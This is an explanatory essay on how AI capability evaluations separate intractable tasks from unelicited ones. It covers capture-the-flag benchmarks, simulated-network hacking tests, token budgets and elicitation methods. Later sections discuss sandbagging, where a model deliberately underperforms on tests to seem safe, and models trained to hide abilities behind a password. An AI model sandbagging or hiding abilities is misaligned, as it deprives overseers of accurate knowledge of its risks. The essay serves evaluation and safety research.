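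In capture-the-flag competitions, teams look for weaknesses in a program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took puzzles from four competitions and rated the difficulty of each by how long it took the first human team to solve it. The times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

The puzzles were divided into subtasks. One puzzle, about a website with a login page, has five. The agent first has to name the file that contains the account details, then the file that contains a flaw, and so on until the last question, which asks for the flag. It gets one attempt at each question before seeing the next one.

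The benchmark produces three scores. The unguided (unaided) score is the share of puzzles the agent solves when given only the goal. The subtask-guided (aided) score is the share in which the agent finds the flag after working through the questions. The subtask score is the share of questions the agent answers correctly, averaged over the puzzles.

Besides suggesting a plan, a question can reveal the answer to the previous one. In one run on the website puzzle, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw, but the next question named that file. GPT-4o then answered all the remaining questions correctly and found the flag. The run counted as a full success on the guided score and as 80% on the subtask score, although the evaluator had supplied the step that GPT-4o failed.

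### What the guidance changed

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, all now obsolete, with one attempt per puzzle:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
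| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance raised four models' scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. But each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one or two puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved seven without guidance and six with it.

Llama 3.1 405B made the largest gain, from three puzzles without guidance to six with it, but even that could easily be luck. If guidance made no difference, any puzzle that Llama solved in only one of the two conditions was equally likely to be solved in either. In the case most favourable to guidance, Llama kept its three successes and added three more. Chance alone would put all three of those differing puzzles in the same condition about a quarter of the time. Over all eight models, 31 of 320 attempts succeeded without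 guidance and 35 with it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags without guidance, GPT-4o found the most with it, and o1-preview answered the largest share of subtask questions. o1-preview answered nearly half of the questions but found only four flags, whether or not it had guidance. Llama 3.1 405B answered a fifth of the questions and found six flags with guidance. One likely reason is that many of the questions ask for a fact about the program, while finding the flag requires an attack that works. Partial credit for subtasks can make a model look much closer to solving a puzzle than it is.

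The guided and unguided runs also had different limits. An unguided agent could take 15 steps in total, while a guided one could take five for each question. On the website puzzle, which had five questions, a guided agent could take up to 25 steps, but no more than five for the flag itself. An agent that needed eight steps to carry out an attack it had already worked out could succeed without guidance and fail with it. To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the budget, the researchers would have had to give the unguided agent the same total number of steps.

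Refusals may have added some noise to the scores. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes declined on ethical grounds, and METR would treat those refusals as spurious failures that should be fixed. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, so a single refusal could lower its score by 2.5 points.

### More attempts and other scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues then gave the two strongest models three attempts at each puzzle and counted the best attempt. They also tried different scaffolds. The standard one prompted the model to write down its plan and reasoning at every step, and the others removed this instruction, added a more flexible command line, or added web search.

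| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| No written plan or reasoning | 15.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| More flexible command line | 20.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's score no longer drops with guidance here, so the earlier drop was probably chance. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight comparisons and never lowered it, which makes it fairly likely that the guided set-up helps. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they use the same puzzles and only two models. The step limits also still differed.

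GPT-4o's unguided score in the standard scaffold rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% with three. Its guided score with one attempt was also 17.5%, so two extra attempts raised the score as much as the subtask questions did.

The difference between guided and unguided runs is clearer on the harder puzzles. Without guidance, no model in any scaffold solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, even with three attempts. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the more flexible command line solved one that had taken just over two hours. More attempts and better tools had not been enough for these puzzles, so the guiding questions probably helped. But the human teams never saw those questions, so a puzzle rated at 52 minutes is easier with guidance than its rating suggests.

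Zhang and colleagues note that no model could solve the hardest puzzle, which took people almost 25 hours, even when the questions pointed to the right method. In the single-attempt runs, no model solved any puzzle rated above 52 minutes, with or without guidance.

If a model that solves a puzzle with guidance is close to solving it alone, the puzzles that models first solved with guidance should be among the next that newer models solve without it. To test this, an evaluator would have to follow each puzzle through several generations of models, because two models with the same total score may have solved different puzzles. Even a positive result would show only that success with guidance is a good predictor of which puzzles are easier. It would not show that GPT-4o had been close to solving them alone, since the newer models would have had more training.

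Models have become much better at this kind of puzzle since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tests before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per run. The puzzles differ from Cybench's, so the percentages aren't comparable, but evaluators no longer need guiding questions to get a useful score from a leading model on tests like these.

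### Network tests that supply no steps

The institute notes that even expert puzzles test skills separately, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers. It therefore built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network is small and weakly defended, with no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

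The institute reports how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, which gives partial credit without help. In Cybench's guided runs, an agent that fails one question still gets the next, but in the simulated network it has to reach each step by itself.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, and Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Most of Mythos's lead came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

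Other models soon caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten. Ten runs are too few to rank these models reliably. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would appear about a third of the time.

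If a model gets stuck early in an unaided test, the test can't measure its skill at the later steps. Another simulated network, Cooling Tower, was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before them. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. To find out, the institute could have started the model beyond the office computers and reported the result as an aided score. The newer version later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, so its whole-task score also covers the industrial part.

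### How the token budget changes the result

A model's results in these tests depend heavily on how many tokens it may read and write in total. In The Last Ones, models were still completing more steps as the budget approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected further gains beyond it. The institute and the security company Irregular concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

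The effect extends beyond hacking to software engineering tests, where the AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On one of those tests, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report.

A model given a larger token budget is still working unaided, but a low limit can hide an ability completely. The AI Security Institute used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February 2026 how quickly models were improving at shorter hacking tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a typical run on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). That run cost $168, and the model's quickest run cost about $50, which would be about 22 million tokens if cost rises in proportion. With a limit of ten million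 tokens, the model would probably have failed every time, and the institute might have reported that the model couldn't break into the network.

Cybench's limits were much lower than these. Most of its models could read 6,000 tokens and write 2,000 at each step, so 15 steps allowed at most 120,000 tokens, about a six-hundredth of what GPT-6.2 Astra typically used on Zero Energy. GPT-4o might not have done much better with higher limits, since older models often went in circles on long tasks. But its 12.5% and its guided score both measure what it could do in a very short attempt.

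### A head start by accident

The Last Ones contains a weakness that the institute put there deliberately. Zero Energy has none. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute describes its aim as testing whether a model can find its own way through a network that experts have designed to be secure. The models received a goal and no list of steps. These were the results:

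| Model | Runs completed successfully | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one cut short by a technical fault | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model before release with its cyber safeguards off.

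The institute had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into some outward-facing computers first. A mistake in the set-up let them skip that step and reach the protected systems, though they had no login details and had to exploit the mistake themselves. According to Thesis9, the institute says the models in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

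This is less help than the administrator's rights gave in the three-step task, but it affects the claim in a similar way. Here too, the chance of completing the whole attack is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking control once inside.

GPT-6.2 Astra took control from its actual starting point in all twelve attempts, so its chance of doing so was at least 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These results are almost no evidence of how often it could get in from the intended starting point. If it got in half the time, it would complete the whole attack between 39% and 50% of the time. If it got in once in fifty tries, it would complete the attack at most 2% of the time. A model this strong could probably get in far more often than once in fifty tries, but this test didn't measure how often.

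The mistake does less to weaken the comparison between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed every time, so the mistake didn't make the network easy. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't establish a limit either. The comparison with earlier tests is also still fairly sound, because the AI Security Institute designs its networks so that the attack begins once the intruder has some initial access. A model in The Last Ones therefore doesn't have to break in from outside either.

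The mistake could make the test more realistic in one respect, because real companies also misconfigure their networks. A model that notices and uses such a gap has shown a skill that matters outside the test. But the institute wanted to know how models would do against a carefully secured network, and the gap made this one less secure than intended.

Other conditions also made the attack easier, though nobody called them help. Zorz reports that the network had automatic protection but no staff to respond to an intrusion, that the institute had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that the software lacked the most recent updates. The institute chose these conditions, whereas the head start came from an error. For someone estimating the danger to a real company, a missing defence matters just as much whether it was deliberate or accidental.

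Whether the error matters therefore depends on the claim. Nobody assisted the models during the runs, and they can clearly take over a hardened network from a limited foothold. There is weaker evidence that they can carry out a whole attack. This matters because, as Thesis9 explains, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity includes the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The institute considers its results support for that rating. They strongly support the part about a hardened target, but the attacks may not have been end-to-end, because the models may have skipped the beginning.

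The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network. If a model then succeeded in all twelve runs from the inside and six of twelve from the outside, the foothold would have roughly doubled its success rate.

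## How to tell an intractable task from one that has not been elicited

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could mean that the network was too hard for the model, or that the model would have succeeded with a better set-up. The score would be zero in both cases, so evaluators need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose an agent attempts the second step of the three-step task, exploiting a flaw to gain an administrator's rights, a hundred times and never succeeds. There are four possible causes:

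| Cause | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The task has no solution | The program has no flaw | A proof that it is impossible, or a working solution |
| The test conditions prevent a solution | The attack needs a longer command than the command line accepts | An attempt by an expert under the same limits |
| The task is unelicited | The agent gives up after one failed attack, but would succeed if told to keep trying | A success under the other conditions |
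| The task is intractable | The agent fails with every prompt, scaffold and budget that evaluators try | None that is conclusive |

A task is unelicited if the model fails it in the test but would succeed under other conditions that still leave the work to the model. A task is intractable if the model fails it under every form of elicitation within a stated budget. A claim that a task is intractable must therefore include a budget and a date.

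Without running the model, an evaluator can check whether the task is impossible or the test is unworkable. If a person solves the task with the same tools and limits, it has a solution and the test allows it. A model may still fail after the evaluator repairs the test, because a failure can have several causes at once.

### How much a hundred failures show

A single success that doesn't come from cheating or a lucky guess shows that the task has a solution, that the test allows it, and that the model can reach it at least occasionally. It doesn't show that the model is reliable.

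Failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a task solved once in 1,000 tries would have shown up |
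|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |

At its original 2% success rate on the second step, the agent would fail a hundred times in a row about 13% of the time, so a hundred failures are compatible with that rate.

Luck also affects which tasks in a benchmark look impossible. If a model solves each of 50 tasks once in 1,000 tries on average, and an evaluator runs it 256 times on each task, it will solve about 11 of them at least once and never solve the other 39. A second evaluator would see it solve a similar number of tasks, but mostly different ones.

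More attempts also allow more lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get any given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. On a set of school arithmetic problems, one model answered 25 questions correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. On the hardest AIME questions, this was true for five out of six.

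With enough attempts, a model would produce almost any text, so Yue and colleagues say it can solve a problem only if it succeeds within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

### More attempts or longer ones

Extra attempts don't help if each one is too short. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If the test allows one search per attempt, a thousand attempts won't be enough unless the agent already knows the director's name or nationality.

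Zhai and colleagues vary two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of tool uses allowed in each attempt. If success rises when the agent is allowed more tool uses, the lower limit was causing some of the failures. If success stops rising, more tool uses probably won't help, though a different prompt or scaffold still might. In the AI Security Institute's network tests, models were still making progress close to the largest budget tried, so their failures are weak evidence that the tasks are intractable.

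### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In a well-known 2025 dispute, researchers disagreed about which of the four causes explained the same failures. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

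One puzzle was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

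The researchers then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers along a line. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble both finding a solution and following logical steps.

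In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original study included such puzzles and scored the models' answers to them as failures.

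Lawsen's other main objection was about answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000, so they could not have listed every move for 13 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there. Lawsen suggested that models were choosing to cut their answers short, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". If so, the full solutions in those cases were unelicited, since the models had room to continue.

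Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models could produce the algorithm. It doesn't show that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves, because a computer running the program would do that.

It also suggests why supplying the algorithm hadn't helped with Tower of Hanoi. The models could probably have produced the algorithm themselves, but struggled to carry out a long series of moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying the algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, though that puzzle is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end, so even a model that followed it perfectly would still have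 had to do the search. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more helpful prompt, which gives the best strategy for both puzzles. It also tests single moves by giving the model only the current position and asking for one move and the resulting position. This lets researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the pieces.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also gave a good reply to the objection about length by pointing out that the first wrong move usually came early. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids both of Lawsen's objections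 by using only Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks.

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as disks are added even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete five disks 73% of the time, eight disks about 8% of the time, and ten disks about three times in 100,000. A steady error rate would therefore produce much of the collapse, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks although it had passed move 100 with ten.

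The word "collapse" also implies more certainty than the sample allowed. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 attempts for each puzzle size, and 25 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 11%. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most likely next token, it never solved the puzzle with eight disks. With the usual random choice among likely tokens, it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts, so it would have about a 91% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 12 attempts. The first setting had therefore failed to elicit an ability the model had. Repeating it a thousand times would not have helped, because the attempts would have been nearly identical.

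In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried two other scaffolds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time and passing the resulting position to the next prompt. The model still did badly from about eight disks. In the other, two copies of the model took turns, and they began to struggle with only four disks, often moving back and forth without making progress. Long answers were therefore not the only obstacle. But with only two scaffolds and ten trials per puzzle, these results are far from showing that no scaffold would have worked.

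The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It also had little trouble with a boat that held two, although most models in the original study had failed with that boat size and three pairs. Those failures showed a limit of particular models in particular conditions, which a different reasoning model from the same year didn't share.

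Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to test reasoning, much as a teacher might ask students to integrate by hand. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can carry out a long procedure in its own text. In mid-2025, the tested models did this unreliably in every set-up researchers had tried. But if the question is whether a model can solve Tower of Hanoi, a ban on tools prevents the easiest solution.

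### When the parts predict a better result

Sometimes a model fails a task even though it can do each part. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of its ability a model uses. In one of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement was typically wrong by about 10%. The model could measure a block repeatedly and average the results. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

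The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulation predicts how tall the towers should be if the model measures as carefully in the larger task as it did in the small one. They compared this prediction with the model's real towers:

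goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model is predicted to average 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half the predicted gain over random picking. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because the prediction accounts for its poor measuring. The score therefore distinguishes a model that can't measure well from one that can but doesn't.

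Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most of them fell short of the prediction, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The larger tasks' extra length didn't explain the drop. The models were able to measure more carefully, since they had done so with the same tool, but the larger tasks didn't elicit that ability.

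When they had to plan two towers and then build them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built about as well as when they only had to build. GPT-4o was excellent when it only had to build, but it lost that advantage when it also had to plan.

The method works best when the parts are easy to combine. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the whole task, although in some tasks they needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best. In a large program, combining the parts can itself be difficult, so a similar shortfall might reflect a missing ability. A model could also make little effort in the small tests, in which case the prediction would be too low and the shortfall would shrink or disappear.

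### Hints with a control

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", a prompt that contains no information about the blocks. Its towers improved, but by much less than the simulation predicted. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, its towers got worse.

An uninformative prompt like this is a useful control for an informative hint. The evaluator can give hints that reveal progressively more, and compare them with encouragement and with a true but irrelevant fact of about the same length. Here are invented success rates at the second step of the three-step task for three agents:

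| Hint | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An irrelevant fact about the network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encouragement to keep trying | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| The name of the program with the flaw | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| A full explanation of the flaw | 50% | 65% | 0% |

Agent A can do the step but gives up too early, so the task had not been elicited from it. Agent B can exploit the flaw once a hint identifies the right program, but it doesn't find that program by itself. Agent C fails even when the flaw is explained, so something besides finding the flaw is also stopping it. It may be unable to write the attack, or the test may prevent the attack from working. The evaluator can check the test by running a complete attack written by an expert.

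Agent B's result doesn't show that it was close to finding the program. Suppose the network has a hundred programs and the agent picks one at random each run. If it can exploit the right one half the time, it will succeed in 0.5% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. There is about a 61% chance that a hundred runs without the hint would all fail, so the two agents could look the same in the first row even if Agent B's true success rate there isn't zero. More runs without the hint would test whether that rate is above zero better than more hints would.

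### Testing the methods on hidden abilities

A failed attempt at elicitation is better evidence that a task is intractable if the same method usually finds abilities a model has. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tests elicitation methods on models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Since the researchers know the ability exists, they can count how often each method misses it.

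On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, the researchers had hidden the ability in some models using a new method designed to resist elicitation, and only further training recovered it. The paper therefore recommends further training where possible, and its results suggest that combining methods also helps.

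A failed attempt to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the method rarely misses abilities that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and a method finds such abilities 80% of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the method found them only 20% of the time, the chance would fall to about 44%. A report that ten prompts failed gives readers little reason to change their minds if the evaluator doesn't know how often such prompts work.

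Further training has the opposite weakness, because it can teach a model new methods as well as elicit those it already has. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. The worked solutions may have supplied methods that the original models lacked.

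### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning without worked solutions seems a cleaner test, because it rewards only the model's own successes. Yue and colleagues argue that this training mostly makes rare successes common. They compared models before and after it in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a large model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version.

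Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 63%, but the share of problems it solves within 256 attempts falls from about 99% to 70%.

The training also teaches a model little when success is very rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and training samples eight attempts, the chance of seeing any success is only 0.8%. Cai and colleagues explain that when all eight fail, the model learns nothing from their rewards under the standard method, because no attempt scores higher than another. A failed run of such training is therefore weak evidence that a task is intractable.

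Other researchers have found some gains beyond the original model's reach. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number solved fell and hid the gains. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, the total rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. But 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%, so some of the newly solved problems were probably within the original model's reach.

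The same caution applies to agents. Zhai and colleagues gave a small model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to build on another. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had never solved and failed one it had solved before. If training had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven among six questions would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, which weren't part of the training, the model gained three questions and lost three. The result is suggestive, but 64 attempts are too few to show that a question was out of reach.

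The two positions may describe different stages of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that the share of problems a very large model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success with one attempt kept improving. The paper describes the early gain both as an expansion of what the model could do and as the unlocking of dormant abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine subtasks a model already solves into longer chains of reasoning that it did not produce before.

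### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

People who assess risk need an upper limit on how much harm a model could do, but they often don't need to know the cause of every failure. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out what would justify such a limit. It distinguishes between what people could make a model do and what a model might do by itself once in use.

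A developer can estimate an upper limit on what attackers could do with a model by having a team play the attackers and try to get dangerous work out of it. The limit is convincing if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research suggests that a hundred full-time contractors would probably have more labour and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. If the contractors can't get a model to help with an attack, those terrorists probably can't either, even if the model is capable of the task and nobody has elicited it.

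It is harder to set an upper bound on what a model might do by itself, because it could perform worse in a test than in use. The most worrying case is sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose to seem safe. A developer who relies on prompting has to list the ways the model might underperform, and argue that general helpfulness training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Such training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, since that reluctance would show up often, but it could easily miss sandbagging that happens only on a few important tests.

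A developer can instead train the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research argues that this works only if the model would also underperform on the training examples, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty is enough to remove the behaviour. Each of these can fail:

- With few examples, the behaviour may never come up in training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training won't have touched the problem.
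- People may be unable to show the model its own best strategy. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the humans might therefore do worse than it could.
- In reinforcement learning, a model might avoid trying the strategies that would reveal its ability, so the training would never reward them. Redwood Research suggests that people could tell it which strategies to try and check that it does.

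Researchers can check part of this argument by testing models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability, as in *The Elicitation Game*. But a model that learned to sandbag in some other way might respond differently. Researchers also can't run this test on an ability that nobody has elicited, because they need to have seen an ability before they can hide it and try to recover it.

Any limit also applies only while conditions stay the same. A team can try what a group of criminals might try, but it can't anticipate every better scaffold or training method that others will publish in the following years. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. If a later test gives a worrying result, a developer that keeps its model on secure servers can restrict access, but one that has published the model can't recall the downloaded copies.

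## Whether help raises scores evenly across model sizes and families

Evaluators often give several models the same help and compare the results. If the help benefits every model equally, the best model with help is also the best without it. But a hint may help a small model more than a large one, or Claude more than Gemini. In Cybench, guiding questions raised some models' scores and lowered others', though mostly by only one or two puzzles. Other researchers have tested this more directly, with conflicting results.

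### What counts as an equal gain

Suppose a hint raises a small model's success rate from 5% to 25% and a large model's from 60% to 80%. Here are three common ways to measure those gains:

| Measure | Small model, 5% to 25% | Large model, 60% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 20 |
| Log odds | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| Share of failures removed | 21% | 50% |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The small model's odds rise from 5/95 to 25/75, a factor of 6.33, so its log odds rise by 1.85. The large model's odds rise from 60/40 to 80/20, a factor of 2.67, so its log odds rise by 0.98. But the large model now fails half as often as before, while the small one still fails about four-fifths as often. The small model therefore gains more when measured by odds, and the large model gains more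 when measured by the proportional drop in failures.

The best way to measure a gain from help depends partly on how the help works. If an evaluator repairs a faulty command line that had ruined half of all otherwise successful runs, every model's score doubles, so a ratio describes the gain well. If the help makes a task easier by a fixed amount, log odds are usually better, because scores have less room to move near 0% and 100%. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a score of 5% to 12.5%, 50% to 73%, and 95% to 98%. The model that started at 50% gains the most points, although the help was equally strong for all three. Log odds are infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, so they can't describe changes from or to those scores. Someone who wants to know how many more tasks a model will complete needs percentage points.

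### Task demands in small models

The claim that obstacles in a test, called task demands, hide more ability in small models than in large ones comes mainly from Hu and Frank (2024), *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They took the idea from tests of young children and predicted that task demands would lower the scores of less capable models more.

They tested 13 models from five families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. In each of four areas, Hu and Frank compared a test with higher demands to one with lower demands:

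| Area | Higher demands | Lower demands | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Word problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant change |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the probability of the right word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
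| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

They called the difference between the two tests the "demand gap". For word prediction they measured it in log probability, and elsewhere in log odds:

demand gap = log odds in the lower-demand test − log odds in the higher-demand test

They also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities showed up earlier in training on the lower-demand tests than on the higher-demand ones.

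Pythia was the main exception, with a demand gap that stayed roughly flat from 1 to 12 billion parameters, perhaps because it had about a tenth as much training text as the other families. OLMo's gap was also fairly flat in the grammar test. Neither family did much better than chance when asked which sentence was correct, so even their largest models may have been too weak for the gap to start shrinking.

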